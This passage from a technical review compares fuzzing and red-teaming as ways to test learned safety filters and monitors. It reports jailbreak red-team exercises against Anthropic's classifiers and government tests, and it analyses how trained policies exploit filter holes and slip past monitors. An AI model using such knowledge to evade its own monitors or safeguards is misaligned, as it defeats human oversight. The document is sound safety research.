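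The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true probability 72% of the time. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of 50, so the remaining 28% of forecasts must have been off by a factor of thousands on average. A simpler method, which fitted a bell curve to all the scores rather than only the highest, had an average error of 2.4 orders of magnitude and underestimated the risk 72% of the time, compared with 34% for the main method. In a smaller experiment with full answers, the main method was right in 75% of cases about whether the worst query would succeed more than half the time.

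The forecasts depend on chance because they use only ten scores. A small test also may not reach the part of the distribution where the straight line holds. The experiments extrapolated by at most a factor of 1,000, while a popular chatbot answers billions of queries.

The most important assumption for a safety filter is that test queries and later queries come from the same distribution. Jones and colleagues did not study people who adapt their queries to the model. Their method could help with best-of-n sampling, which leaves the policy unchanged. But training changes the policy and therefore every elicitation probability, so a line fitted before training may not hold afterwards.

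Jones and colleagues discuss searching for failures by optimization as an alternative, but object that it can find failures too rare to occur in practice. This objection is reasonable for ordinary users but much weaker for a policy that trains behind a filter, because training can make those rare failures common.

### From a fuzzer's risk to a policy's risk

Suppose three million independent tests have found no hole. With 95% confidence, the probability that such a test lands in a hole is at most one in a million. What this implies for a policy depends on how differently the policy chooses its actions. Let M be the largest factor by which the policy is more likely than the tests to produce any particular case. Then

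P(hole under the policy) ≤ M · P(hole under the tests)

If M is 10, the policy's risk is at most one in 100,000. If M is a million, the bound is 100%, which is useless because it holds for every policy. The number of clean tests needed for a given level of risk is proportional to M. The table shows what it takes to be 95% confident that at most 1% of the policy's actions fall in a hole, at the speeds of Kang and colleagues' random tests.

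| M | Clean tests needed | As fast as the walker | As slow as CARLA |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 300 | 30 seconds | 1.5 hours |
| 1,000 | 300,000 | 8 hours | 2 months |
| 1,000,000 | 300 million | 11 months | 170 years |

Some forms of optimization have a known limit on M if the tests come from the base distribution. For best-of-n sampling, the limit is n, so a developer who never draws more than 1,000 samples can use the middle row without knowing where the holes are. For the ideal result of training with a KL penalty, the limit is e^(R/β), where R is the difference between the highest and lowest possible rewards. If R is 1, the limit is about 22,000 when β is 0.1 and about 485 million when β is 0.05.

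Real training may not reach that ideal result, but a developer can measure the KL divergence of the finished policy. This gives a weaker guarantee. If the tests bound the hole's probability at ε, the policy's share h in the hole must satisfy

h · ln(h/ε) + (1 − h) · ln((1 − h)/(1 − ε)) ≤ KL

With ε at one in a million, a divergence of 0.08 limits h to about 1%. The limit rises to 9.5% at a divergence of 1 and to 100% at 13.8. At a divergence of 1, a thousand times as many clean tests would lower the limit only from 9.5% to 5.9%.

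Small changes compound over long runs. If a policy becomes at most twice as likely to choose any given move, a particular sequence of 100 moves can become 2^100 times as likely, a factor of about 10^30. A limit on M for single actions is therefore of little use for judging the risk from holes that the policy reaches only through a long series of moves.

No finite M exists if the policy can do something the tests never include. Böhme makes the same point about ordinary software, where a fuzzer that generates only small files gives no information about faults that only large files trigger. Fuzzers that vary only the starting state have the same limitation.

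For a bound to apply to the policy, the developer would therefore need independent tests from a fixed distribution that includes everything the policy might do, a reliable oracle, a filter that does not change afterwards, and a limit on M that holds throughout training. The developer can lower M by choosing tests that resemble the trained policy's behavior. Suppose half the tests come from a stand-in policy, and the real policy is at most ten times as likely as the stand-in to produce any given case. M is then at most 20, and 6,000 clean tests are enough for the 1% target. But the developer would have to justify the factor of ten, since two training runs can end up exploiting different holes in the filter.

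The easiest way to reduce M to 1 is to freeze the policy after training and test it under deployment conditions. If the policy has learned to exploit a hole in the filter regularly, the test will reveal it quickly. The test comes too late if the policy trains on a real robot or with real users, and its result stops applying if the policy keeps learning after deployment.

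## How red-teaming of learned monitors compares with fuzzing

A bound from fuzzing covers only the kinds of cases the fuzzer can generate. A red team can try anything its members think of, but its attempts do not come from a fixed distribution, so they support much weaker statistical claims. Most of the published red-team tests discussed here are of language-model filters, and they measure effort in hours of work or prompts sent.

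### How a red-team exercise is run

For the first large test of Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers, Sharma and colleagues chose 405 participants from 800 applicants, including professors, professional red-teamers and newcomers. Only about 183 were active, meaning they sent at least 15 prompts and the filter blocked them at least three times. Participants knew the system's general design but could only send it prompts and read the replies.

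Participants had to find a universal jailbreak, a single strategy that gets detailed answers to nearly all questions in a forbidden area. The test had ten such questions and ran for about two months. Prizes grew with the number of questions answered and totaled $95,000.

A model without safeguards first answered each question, and a language model turned those answers into a list of key points. Another model then scored each submitted answer against the list. An answer passed if it scored at least half the unguarded model's average. For most of the program, participants could resubmit once after learning which answers had passed.

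Sharma and colleagues estimated the hours of red-teaming from usage logs, which they calibrated against what participants reported. Their best estimate was 4,720 hours, with a 90% interval from 3,242 to 7,417.

None of the 113 reports answered all ten questions. Nine answered more than six with half the detail of the unguarded model's answers, and none answered more than five in full detail. However, this version of the filter refused about 44% of ordinary traffic, far too much for a product. These participants did not test the later version, which increased refusals by only 0.38 percentage points.

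The judging was easier to beat than the filter. Many of the best submissions exploited weaknesses in the scoring, and Sharma and colleagues think many of these answers were much less useful than their scores suggest. One report seemed to have answered every question, but it had benefited from a software error outside the classifiers. The results also depended on which questions were chosen, since more than 30 reports answered the easiest question and only four answered the hardest.

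In a model-driven exercise, a language model writes the attacks instead of people. This is close to fuzzing if the model works by altering earlier attacks. In a mixed exercise, people choose the strategy and software suggests or tests variations. The types are hard to separate in practice, and some participants in this test used other language models to help them.

### Three rounds against a story filter

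An older experiment comes closer to measuring how hard a filter's errors are to find. *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability* (Ziegler, Nix and colleagues, 2022) describes a system built at Redwood Research to continue short stories. A language model reads three sentences and proposes a fourth, and a learned filter rejects the proposal if it seems to describe an injury to a character. Anything at least as bad as a cut or a bruise counted as an injury, including illness and death.

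They first trained the filter on 166,210 ordinary examples. They then looked for injurious texts that it passed and added these to the training data, a method called adversarial training. There were three rounds, each with a different kind of search:

| Round | Who searched | Texts added | Share that labelers judged injurious |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | contractors writing by hand | 1,492 | 46% |
| 2 | the language model GPT-3, paraphrasing texts from round 1 | 12,514 | 21% |
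| 3 | contractors with a tool that suggested word changes | 4,904 | 62% |

To test the result, Ziegler and colleagues measured how long contractors needed to find one failure. The ranges are 95% confidence intervals.

| Search | Original filter | After all three rounds |
|---|---|---|
| By hand | 20 minutes (16–24) | 44 minutes (31–67) |
| With the tool | 13 minutes (12–14) | 26 minutes (24–29) |

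Adversarial training therefore doubled the effort needed, and the tool roughly halved it. In a larger test with the tool, each contractor attacked a randomly assigned version of the filter each day without knowing which one. This is a good design for a red-team test because differences in skill between contractors should mostly cancel out. Adversarial training doubled the time per failure in this test as well.

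The failure rate on ordinary inputs hardly changed. Among 100,033 new texts not designed to fool the filter, 2,447 were injurious, and the original and final filters each passed two of these. Two misses are compatible with any false negative rate from about 0.01% to 0.3%, so the test could not have detected even a large improvement. Ziegler and colleagues also estimated that the complete system would produce 3.0 injurious texts per 100,000 outputs with the original filter and 2.2 with the final one, but the intervals overlapped almost completely.

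Both filters used a very strict threshold in this test. They rejected any text with a danger score above about 0.2%, including about a quarter of harmless texts. This barely reduced quality, because the system could propose another sentence, and raters liked the filtered stories about as much as the unfiltered ones. A filter on a robot or a chatbot can't reject harmless cases as freely.

The doubled search time is also weaker evidence of safety than it seems, because the time needed to find a failure depends on who is searching and how serious the failure has to be. The final filter had trained on failures from both kinds of search in the second table, so it may partly have learned to recognize the contractors' style. Many of the contractors' later finds were borderline, such as a sentence that only hinted at an earlier death. Yet one of the researchers, using the same tool, took about an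 hour to find a text where a character unambiguously dies.

Borderline cases make the oracle less reliable too. Two labelers disagreed on 0.39% of the ordinary test texts but on 10.2% of the adversarial ones.

### Four versions of Anthropic's filter

Cunningham and colleagues report red-team tests of four successive designs. The first has one filter for the user's prompt and another for the model's answer. The second has a single filter that reads both together. In the third, a small filter screens everything and sends suspicious conversations to a larger one, which saves money. The fourth does the first screening with a probe, a tiny classifier that reads the internal activity of the model it protects.

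A failure is "high-risk" here if a strategy gets answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions, each at least half as detailed as an unguarded model's answer.

| Design | Red-team queries | High-risk failures | Failures per million queries | Real traffic refused | Relative computing cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate filters | 695,000 | 13 | 18.7 | 0.073% | 100 |
| Single filter | 226,000 | 2 | 8.9 | 0.038% | 150 |
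| Two stages | 569,000 | 5 | 8.8 | 0.036% | 27.8 |
| Two stages with probe | 198,000 | 1 | 5.1 | 0.050% | 3.5 |

The savings in computing are large and easy to measure, but the gain in robustness is less certain because it rests on so few failures. If the first and last designs had the same true failure rate, the last would still account for at most one of their 14 combined failures about 15% of the time. This calculation also treats the queries as independent, although one person may send thousands while developing a single strategy. Cunningham and colleagues also changed the protected model, half of the questions, and the prizes between some of the tests.

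The person who found the one failure in the last design reported spending 30 hours on it, but all the participants together spent about 1,736 hours. The first figure leaves out the time spent by participants who found nothing, so 1,736 hours per failure is the better measure for comparing designs, though with only one failure it is very rough.

Severity fell along with the number of failures. Four of the 13 strategies against the first design got answers to all eight questions, as did one of the two against the second. No participant in the prize program managed this against the third or fourth design. But experts working outside the program found universal jailbreaks for the third, with substantial effort and automated tools, so the program's count of zero from 569,000 queries did not show that none existed.

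Getting past the filter may also make the answers worse, which a simple count of failures doesn't measure. Cunningham and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4 a difficult science test. It scored 74.2% normally, 49% with one strategy that red-teamers had used, and 32.3% with another. An attacker might find a strategy that lowers the score less.

### A clean record for five days

Anthropic also ran a week-long public test in February 2025, with eight questions about chemical weapons. The 339 participants spent about 3,700 hours on it and had more than 300,000 chats (Anthropic, 2025). Nobody got through all eight questions in the first five days. Four people did in the last two days, and Anthropic judged that one of them had found a universal jailbreak.

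A developer who stopped after five days would have reported a clean record. The statistical bounds for clean records would not have applied, because the participants were learning as they went, much as an adaptive fuzzer does. Anthropic had also announced prizes of $10,000 and $20,000 on the third day, which may have attracted more skilled people or more effort.

Participants learned from an automatic grader whether an answer was detailed enough, which made their search easier than a real attacker's. The grader refused to grade about 1% of submissions, and Anthropic estimates that a better procedure would have changed the outcome of 0.26% of all submissions. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged all week, whereas a company could respond to attacks on a real product.

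### Tests by the UK AI Security Institute

Government testers have had more success than the prize programs. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025) states that the institute's experts found universal jailbreaks in every system they tested. The answers they obtained were nearly as accurate as those of a similar model without safeguards.

The institute mainly reports how long its experts needed to break each system's safeguards. For questions about biological misuse, they needed 10 minutes for one system, using a publicly known weakness, and more than seven hours for another released six months later, which required a new strategy. Since the experts succeeded every time, these figures omit no failed searches. They do depend on one team's skill, and the institute expects that a novice would need far longer.

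The time needed to break a single system also varies by subject. In the talk *State of Jailbreaks*, the institute's Xander Davies describes a model that took about five hours to break for biological misuse but about 10 minutes for other harmful subjects. Developers often build extra filters for one subject, so a good result on that subject is weak evidence about the others. General capability is also a poor predictor, explaining only about 10% of the variation in resistance to attack across the models in a public competition.

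Later systems have remained vulnerable. According to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* (2026), the institute needed six hours to develop a strategy that got past the safeguards of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 on every malicious cyber request in its test. OpenAI then updated the safeguards, but a configuration problem kept the institute from checking how well the final version worked.

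These tests are hard to combine with Anthropic's. The UK AI Security Institute's chapter on safeguards gives search times without refusal rates, so a system that takes seven hours to break might also refuse many more harmless requests. What counts as a "vulnerability" also varies. In a summary of its work, the institute counts dozens of vulnerabilities from biosecurity tests with OpenAI and Anthropic, and 62,000 from a test of AI agents with the company Gray Swan. The larger count doesn't mean that agents are a thousand times less safe, just as thousands of "unique" crashes of a walking robot don't mean thousands of separate flaws.

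### People and machines against the same filter

A fair comparison of human and automated search requires running both on the same filter. The experiments above allow only partial comparisons, but these are informative.

By a rough estimate, a contractor with the tool was about 400 times faster than random testing at finding a failure in the story filter. With the original filter, about 3 in 100,000 of the system's outputs contained an injury, so a tester reading random outputs would have to read about 33,000 to find one. At an assumed ten seconds each, that would take 93 hours, while the contractor needed 13 minutes.

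Most of the contractors' advantage over random testing comes from the work required of the oracle, which decides whether each output is a failure. Generating 33,000 sentences takes little compute, but somebody has to read them. In a driving simulator, software can check for collisions with almost no extra computation, so random testing is much more competitive. The two methods also find different faults. Random testing finds injuries that the system would actually write, while a contractor may produce a strange text that the system would almost never propose without further training.

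The percentages in the table imply that the contractors' first round produced about 690 confirmed failures and that mutation, in the form of GPT-3 paraphrases of that material, added about 2,600 more. But each paraphrase started from a text that a person had written, so the paraphrasing round mostly tested variants of failures that people had already found. It also produced many false alarms, since labelers judged 79% of the paraphrases not to be clearly injurious.

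Ziegler and colleagues also tried to train a language model to find failures without a human starting point. They had no automatic way to tell whether a text was injurious, so they rewarded the model for texts on which two classifiers strongly disagreed. Often one classifier had flagged a harmless text, and the model kept producing texts that resembled each other. They did not pursue the method far enough to measure its success rate, so this is weak evidence against automated search in general.

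Anthropic's tests are a clearer case of people finding what automated tests had missed. Sharma and colleagues generated jailbreak attempts by combining known techniques. The later version of their filter, trained to block chemical-weapons questions, let through fewer than 5% of these attempts, while the model alone let through 86%. No single technique got answers to all ten questions, which they took as a sign that the filter also resisted universal jailbreaks. Within a week of the start of the demonstration, people had found a universal jailbreak for a filter of the same type on the same subject. The automated test used a fixed collection of techniques, though, so a search that adapts to the filter's responses might have done better.

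Automated search has improved since then. In February 2026, the UK AI Security Institute announced an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. Developers therefore can't assume that finding a new strategy takes a large human team.

### The two approaches side by side

The fuzzing figures in the table come from tests of driving policies in the CARLA simulator, which had no safety filter.

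| | Fuzzing | Red-teaming | Do the published units allow a comparison? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faults per unit of effort | 6 to 24 crashes per hour of computing in CARLA | one failure per 13 to 44 minutes for the story filter; one per 1,736 hours for Anthropic's last design | No. Computing time and human time differ, and a crash is a single case while a jailbreak is a strategy |
| Variety of faults | 2 to 10 clusters of crash behavior in CARLA | number of forbidden questions that one strategy answers | No. The first counts kinds of failure, the second how widely one failure applies |
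| Notion of coverage | code, neurons or states that the tests reached | subjects and questions on the test list | No. Neither shows how many holes remain |
| Stopping rule | estimated chance of a new discovery, if the tests meet the assumptions | usually a deadline, or the first success | No. A deadline gives no estimate of risk |
| Quality of the oracle | good for collisions and falls, poor for text | people or language models, with 10.2% disagreement on adversarial stories | Partly, if both searches use the same oracle |
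| Likeness to the policy's search | usually changes the situation and keeps the policy fixed | adapts over many attempts, but usually changes the prompt and keeps the model fixed | No common measure |

The strongest argument for human red-teamers is that they can use knowledge from outside the test. A participant who reads how a filter works can think of a new type of attack, while a fuzzer that makes small changes may never leave the region around its seeds. In the robot-arm example, a person could ask what happens at a speed of 9.1.

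Fuzzing is better than red teaming for measuring how often a filter fails. Another team can run the same fuzzer with the same settings and find a similar number of failures, and a fixed set of random tests gives a valid bound on the failure rate. Red-team results are harder to reproduce, since a second group of 339 people might succeed on the first day or not at all. Red teams can still produce useful statistics if developers plan for them, as they did for the story filter by assigning contractors at random, but those statistics compare filters under one kind of attack and don't estimate how many vulnerabilities remain.

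The methods also work well in sequence. People can look for new types of failure, a fuzzer can vary each one to find how far it extends, and a separate set of independent tests can measure how often it occurs. The paraphrasing round did the second step, and only a small share of the cases it produced were real injuries, which shows why each new case needs checking.

### What each search gets rewarded for

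Red-teamers respond to their incentives, much as a policy responds to its reward. Sharma and colleagues paid for answers that scored at least half as high as the unguarded model's, and many participants found ways to raise the score without getting much useful information. In later tests, Cunningham and colleagues gave larger prizes for strategies that got more questions answered, and a bonus for each especially detailed answer. These changes were meant to find more serious failures, but they make the counts from earlier and later tests less comparable.

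None of these incentives matches the reward of a policy that trains behind a filter. A chatbot's training might reward it for pleasing users or completing tasks, while the red team earns money for extracting information about weapons. A jailbreak can therefore be very serious when a malicious user finds it, even though ordinary training would never reinforce it. A red team may also ignore mildly harmful answers that users like and the filter passes, because finding them earns no prize, even though training could make them common.

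Results also depend on which part of the system the searchers control. Red teams usually change a chatbot's prompt, as some fuzzers do, so the model's own refusals stop some attacks before the filter has to. This protection can be small. When Sharma and colleagues replayed a sample of their red-teamers' prompts, 16% succeeded against a model without safety training, 14% against the normal model, and 0.5% with both filters added. The contractors in the story experiment wrote the proposed sentence themselves, which is closer to how a policy searches.

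A developer could make a red team's search even more like the policy's by paying the team to earn the same reward. In Road Runner, they could let people play behind the Blocker and pay them for each point they score, without mentioning deaths. Someone who discovered the trick in the corner would have a reason to keep using it, and the developer would see the deaths in the recording. People would probably find the trick in fewer games than a fuzzer searching for high scores, but the fuzzer could play for as long as the policy will.

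## Repairing a filter, proving it sound and limiting the policy's search

When a fuzzer or a red team finds a hole in a filter, developers can retrain the filter on it. Retraining can cause new failures while it removes old ones, so they have to test for both old and new failures. For small systems with known equations, researchers can now prove that a learned filter has no holes. For other systems, developers can try to keep the policy from searching hard enough to find the remaining holes.

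### Retraining on the crashes that fuzzers find

Kang and colleagues repaired the policy of the two-legged walking robot six times, each time with the crashes found by one of their six methods. There was no filter in this experiment, but retraining a filter on its known failures could go wrong in similar ways. They split the crashes into single steps and mixed 10,000 of these with 90,000 steps from the robot's original training. Training drew each crash step ten times as often as a normal one, so about 53% of the steps drawn came from crashes. They then ran all six methods on each repaired policy for another 12 hours.

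The table shows how the number of crashes changed. Each row is a repair, and each column is the method that tested the result.

| Repaired with crashes from | Random testing | MDPFuzz | CureFuzz | G-Model | SeqDivFuzz | QDFuzz |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random testing | −8.1% | −24.5% | −0.2% | −7.9% | +15.3% | −51.2% |
| MDPFuzz | −10.7% | −19.5% | −0.7% | −9.1% | +23.5% | −59.3% |
| CureFuzz | +47.8% | +26.1% | 0.0% | −13.1% | +17.6% | −57.7% |
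| G-Model | +27.6% | +15.3% | −2.4% | −14.1% | +17.6% | +2.9% |
| SeqDivFuzz | −17.5% | −6.7% | −2.0% | −11.9% | −11.8% | −79.5% |
| QDFuzz | +15.1% | +30.7% | −1.5% | −19.5% | +22.4% | −41.5% |

No repair increased the crashes found by the method that had supplied its data, but when a different method did the testing, crashes increased in 12 of 30 cases. A developer who retested only with the original fuzzer would have picked QDFuzz's repair as the best, with 41.5% fewer crashes, even though random testing and MDPFuzz both found more crashes after that repair than before. After the repair with CureFuzz's crashes, random testing found 6,502 crashes, up from 4,399.

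Five of the 12 increases are in the SeqDivFuzz column and could be due to chance, because the counts there are around 100. The other seven involve thousands of crashes each.

SeqDivFuzz's crashes helped against all six methods, even though it found only 85, compared with MDPFuzz's 8,952. Kang and colleagues think this is because SeqDivFuzz discards similar tests and so keeps a more varied set. They suspect that CureFuzz's crashes did harm because they were so abnormal that they pulled the policy away from ordinary situations. Both explanations are plausible, but the evidence comes from one robot, and Kang and colleagues don't report how much the results vary between repeated repairs.

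Kang and colleagues also ran each repaired policy on 1,000 random cases that they had kept out of the fuzzing. The original policy failed in 16 of them. The repair with SeqDivFuzz's crashes fixed 14 of those failures but broke 14 cases that the original policy had handled, so the total stayed at 16. The repair with MDPFuzz's crashes fixed 12 and broke 9, and the one with random testing's crashes fixed 10 and broke 20. These counts are too small to rank the repairs, but they show why a developer should rerun tests that the system used to pass.

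Repairing filters has helped in practice, but it has not removed all their flaws. Correcting the labels for Road Runner still left about 100 deaths per million frames, and adversarial training of the story filter only doubled the time contractors needed to find a failure.

### What a monitor learns from the same crashes

Kang and colleagues intended their crash classifiers as monitors that warn when the robot is about to fall. For each fuzzer, they built a set of 3,000 examples, of which 30% were crashes. Each example contained the robot's observations and actions over 25 steps, taken from just before the fall for crashes and from a random point in a successful run for normal examples.

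The accuracy of 93% to 100% on other methods' crashes makes the monitors look better at detecting crashes than they are, because a monitor that never raised an alarm would score 70%. The lowest score, 93.17%, came from a monitor trained on crashes found by random testing and tested on crashes found by CureFuzz. Its false positive rate was 0.24%, so nearly all its errors were missed crashes. If the test examples had the same 30% share of crashes, it missed about 22% of the crashes.

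The highest false positive rate was 5.16% per 25-step window, for a monitor trained on CureFuzz's crashes and tested on G-Model's. A full run of 300 steps contains 12 such windows. If errors in different windows are independent, this monitor would raise a false alarm in about 47% of safe runs. A monitor with a rate of 0.24% would do so in about 3%.

These results do not show that a monitor would withstand a policy trained against it. The walking policy was fixed, and it was not rewarded for falling or for looking normal before it fell. All the crashes came from that one policy, so the monitors may have learned only how this particular robot stumbles. Training that rewarded falls and penalized alarms would favor the kinds of fall that the monitor misses, and the monitor already misses 22% of falls, which is a very large share.

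The task was also fairly easy. The robot may already be visibly out of balance in the last 25 steps before a fall, and random moments from successful runs probably include few near-falls. To test the monitors under search pressure, researchers could train a policy with that reward and penalty, then measure how the share of missed crashes changes during training.

### Proving that a barrier function has no holes

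A proof covers every state, so it avoids the problem of choosing test cases. Its guarantee does not depend on the factor M, which made the bounds from clean tests weak for an optimized policy.

The proofs so far are mostly about barrier functions, such as the function h that is positive in the safe region and zero at its edge. Suppose the state x changes at a rate of f(x) + g(x)u, where f(x) is the motion without any control and g(x)u is the effect of the action u. In *Scalable Verification of Neural Control Barrier Functions Using Linear Bound Propagation*, Vertovec, Mathiesen and colleagues (2025) set out to prove two conditions for a learned h:

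- h(x) < 0 in every unsafe state
- wherever h(x) ≥ 0, some allowed action u gives ∇h(x) · (f(x) + g(x)u) + αh(x) ≥ 0

Here ∇h(x) is the gradient of h, which gives its rate of change in each direction, and α is a positive constant. The first condition keeps unsafe states out of the region that h labels safe. The second guarantees that the system always has an action that keeps it in that region. A filter that always finds and enforces such an action keeps the system in the region, and therefore safe, whatever the policy proposes.

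A verifier tries to prove the conditions for a whole region of states at once. Suppose a drone is d meters from a wall, the wind pushes it toward the wall at 2 m/s, and its motors can push back at only 1 m/s. A developer proposes h = d, with α = 1. The best the drone can do is approach the wall at 1 m/s, so the second condition becomes d − 1 ≥ 0. A search over distances from 0 to 2 meters might go like this:

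| Distances checked | Possible values of d − 1 | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 2 | −1 to 1 | unclear, so split |
| 1 to 2 | 0 to 1 | proved |
| 0 to 1 | −1 to 0 | unclear, so split |
| 0 to 0.5 | −1 to −0.5 | counterexample |

One counterexample is enough to reject h, and rejecting it is correct here because the drone will hit the wall in this wind wherever it starts.

For a neural network, the hard part is finding the range of possible values. Vertovec and colleagues divide the state space into small regions, which are triangles in two dimensions. In each region, they calculate linear upper and lower bounds on the network's output, its slope and the system's dynamics. If these bounds are too loose to give an answer, the method splits the region along its longest edge and tries again. The bounds can make the method reject a valid region at first, but never accept an invalid one.

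This took 1.66 seconds for one network that a general-purpose logic solver needed 635 seconds to verify. The largest network, with layers of 128, 256 and 128 neurons, took 145 seconds. The slowest case was a smaller network that took 36 minutes and involved more than three million regions.

A ReLU unit outputs its input if it is positive and zero otherwise. A network built from these units divides the state space into pieces and is linear within each one. *Efficient Verification and Falsification of ReLU Neural Barrier Certificates* (Ren, Xue and colleagues, 2025) uses this property in a verifier that only has to check the pieces containing part of the boundary h = 0. It finds the first of these by repeatedly halving a line between a safe state and an unsafe one, then moves from each piece to its neighbors. In each piece, it searches for a point on the boundary where the system would move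 from the safe side to the unsafe side.

Their systems have a fixed controller, so the proof doesn't have to cover a choice of actions. It must also show that every starting state is inside the safe region. The verifier found counterexamples for 7 of the 24 networks they tested, so training a network to satisfy the conditions doesn't guarantee that it will.

Developers usually alternate between training and verification, adding each counterexample to the training data. *Set-Based Training of Neural Barrier Certificates for Safety Verification of Dynamical Systems* (Kranzlmüller, Koller and colleagues, 2026) combines the two steps. It calculates the loss, the number that training tries to reduce, from whole sets of states instead of individual states, using the worst value that the network could produce anywhere in each set. If the loss reaches zero, that proves the barrier certificate's conditions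 hold everywhere, without a separate verification step.

This worked in all ten attempts on each of 13 test systems. On an eight-dimensional system it took 1.0 seconds on average, while an established tool took 47.7 seconds and succeeded 80% of the time. But the network's design had to suit the problem. Of the three designs compared, the simplest never succeeded on a two-dimensional system with exponential dynamics.

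| | State dimensions | Networks | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vertovec and colleagues | 2 to 4 | up to 256 neurons in a layer | 1.7 seconds to 36 minutes |
| Ren and colleagues | 2 to 6 | up to 128 neurons in a layer, but about 20 in six dimensions | 4 seconds to 8.6 hours |
| Kranzlmüller and colleagues | 2 to 9 | very small, with ten or fewer neurons in a layer in the designs compared | 0.5 to 19 seconds on average |

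These systems are much smaller than those most learned filters have to handle. Even a 64-by-64-pixel grayscale image has 4,096 dimensions. Special structure might make some larger problems easy, but none of these results comes close to covering a filter that works from images or text.

### What a proof takes for granted

The proof only covers the equations, so the filter can still fail in the real world if the equations are wrong. If the drone's developer had assumed a wind of 0.5 m/s, the motors could always have pushed the drone away from the wall, and the verifier would have correctly proved h = d valid. In a real wind of 2 m/s, the drone would still crash. Sue and colleagues had a similar problem with their soft robotic arm because their simulator was inaccurate.

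A developer can prove that the conditions hold for a range of equations. For instance, the function h = d is valid for any wind up to 1 m/s. In other cases, covering more possibilities makes the safe region smaller and the filter more cautious. The method of Vertovec and colleagues can use a neural network as the model of the dynamics, but the proof then applies to that network, which has its own errors.

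The definition of "unsafe" matters just as much. One of their test systems, a cart that balances a pole, counts as unsafe only if the cart moves more than two meters from the center, however far the pole leans. These methods do not apply directly to a chatbot, because there are no known equations for how a user will respond and no exact definition of a harmful answer.

If unsafe behavior earns reward, a policy that trains on the real system can still get it past a proven filter where the proof's equations or its definition of safety are wrong. The developer then needs to test the model of the world instead of the classifier, which may be easier because engineers can measure things like wind speed.

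### Can a classifier approve an endless series of changes?

Scrivens (2026), in *Information-Theoretic Limits of Safety Verification for Self-Improving Systems*, argues that a learned classifier is the wrong tool for approving changes that an AI system proposes to its own parameters, the numbers that determine its behavior. A "gate" accepts or rejects each change, which is close to filtering a policy's training updates instead of its actions.

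Let δₙ be the gate's false negative rate at step n, meaning the share of unsafe changes that it accepts. Let aₙ be the share of safe changes that it accepts. Scrivens requires two things of the gate:

- δ₁ + δ₂ + δ₃ + … is finite
- a₁ + a₂ + a₃ + … is infinite

The first condition means that the system has some chance of never accepting an unsafe change, even over an infinite series. The second means that the system never stops improving. A gate that rejects everything meets only the first condition.

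The theorem assumes that safe and unsafe changes overlap in whatever features the gate examines, so that any set of features found among safe changes also occurs among unsafe ones. It follows that

aₙ ≤ C · δₙᵇ

where C and b depend on how much the two groups overlap, and b is between 0 and 1. So a gate that accepts very few unsafe changes must also reject most safe ones.

Suppose the developer lets the false negative rate shrink as n^(−p), with p above 1 so that the total risk is finite. Then aₙ is at most C · n^(−pb). Under the theorem's conditions, b can be close enough to 1 that pb is above 1, which makes the total of the aₙ finite too. With p = 2, b = 0.75 and C = 2, for example, the total is at most about 5.2, so the system could expect to make only about five improvements in total, even if every proposed change were safe.

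Scrivens also calculates the best possible result for a limited number of steps. In one example, the gate scores each change, and the scores of safe and unsafe changes follow bell curves whose averages are one standard deviation apart. If the δₙ may add up to at most 1, the aₙ can add up to at most 9 after 100 steps, 33 after 10,000, and 87 after a million. For a gate that accepted half of all safe changes, the aₙ would add up to 500,000 after a million steps.

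### How far the theorem reaches

The algebra is short and seems sound, but the assumptions leave several ways to avoid the conclusion. Scrivens points out that the argument fails for some risk budgets that shrink more slowly but still have a finite sum, such as 1/(n · (ln n)²). In the bell-curve example, the best classifier meets both conditions with this budget, though its improvements become very rare.

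The first condition also leaves out how often the system proposes unsafe changes. The risk at step n is δₙ multiplied by the probability that the proposed change is unsafe. If that probability falls quickly enough, for example as 1/n², even a gate with a constant error rate has a finite total risk. If the system is learning to get past the gate, the probability may rise instead, in which case the theorem understates the risk.

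The overlap between safe and unsafe parameter sets depends on what information the gate uses. If safety is a fixed property of the parameters, no set is both safe and unsafe, so the two groups do not overlap for a gate that uses every parameter. They overlap when the gate reduces the parameters to a few summary features. A gate that uses every parameter could still fail, but only because the rule separating the groups is too hard to learn.

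*Empirical Validation of the Classification–Verification Dichotomy for AI Safety Gates* (Scrivens, 2026) reports the experiments, which used a neural network with 240 parameters to steer a simulated robot around three obstacles. Random changes to a safe version of this network left it safe about 19% of the time. All 18 classifiers that Scrivens tried failed. Two deep networks classified their 1,000 training examples perfectly but did little better than chance on new changes. For one of them, the shares of safe changes it accepted added up to 66, and the shares of unsafe changes it accepted added up to 52.

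These failures are only weak support for the theorem. At least 12 of the 18 classifiers saw all 240 parameters, so the overlap assumption does not hold for them. They more likely failed because they had too few training examples; ten of them had 1,000 and another had 200. Almost any classifier would also fail this test, because a gate with a fixed threshold accumulates infinite risk over infinitely many steps, even with a false negative rate of one in a billion. The classifiers kept a roughly constant error rate, so the experiment did not measure what happens when a developer tightens the threshold on the theorem's schedule.

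### A verifier that measures distance

Scrivens's alternative is a "ball verifier". It starts from a set of parameters θ₀ that a full simulation has shown to be safe, and accepts new parameters θ only if

‖θ − θ₀‖ < m/L

where m is the smallest distance between the robot's path and any obstacle in the simulation, and L is the most that the path can move for each unit of change in the parameters. A change smaller than m/L moves the path by less than m, so the robot cannot reach an obstacle.

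In the main test, m was 0.326 and L was 44.57, which gives a radius of 0.0073. The verifier accepted all 500 proposed changes and made no false accepts. Each check took 0.01 milliseconds, compared with 410 milliseconds for a full simulation.

However, Scrivens tested the verifier on random changes about one-thirtieth the size of those given to the classifiers. A typical change in the classifiers' test had a length of about 0.155, or 21 times the radius of the ball, and the verifier would have accepted fewer than one in a million of them. All 500 of the smaller changes were safe, so a gate that accepted everything would have had the same perfect record.

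The verifier is also a classifier under the theorem's definition, since it applies a fixed yes-or-no rule to the parameters. The theorem's limit does not apply to it because the ball contains no unsafe changes, so safe and unsafe changes do not overlap there. Its advantage is that a proof, rather than a sample of labeled examples, establishes the safe region.

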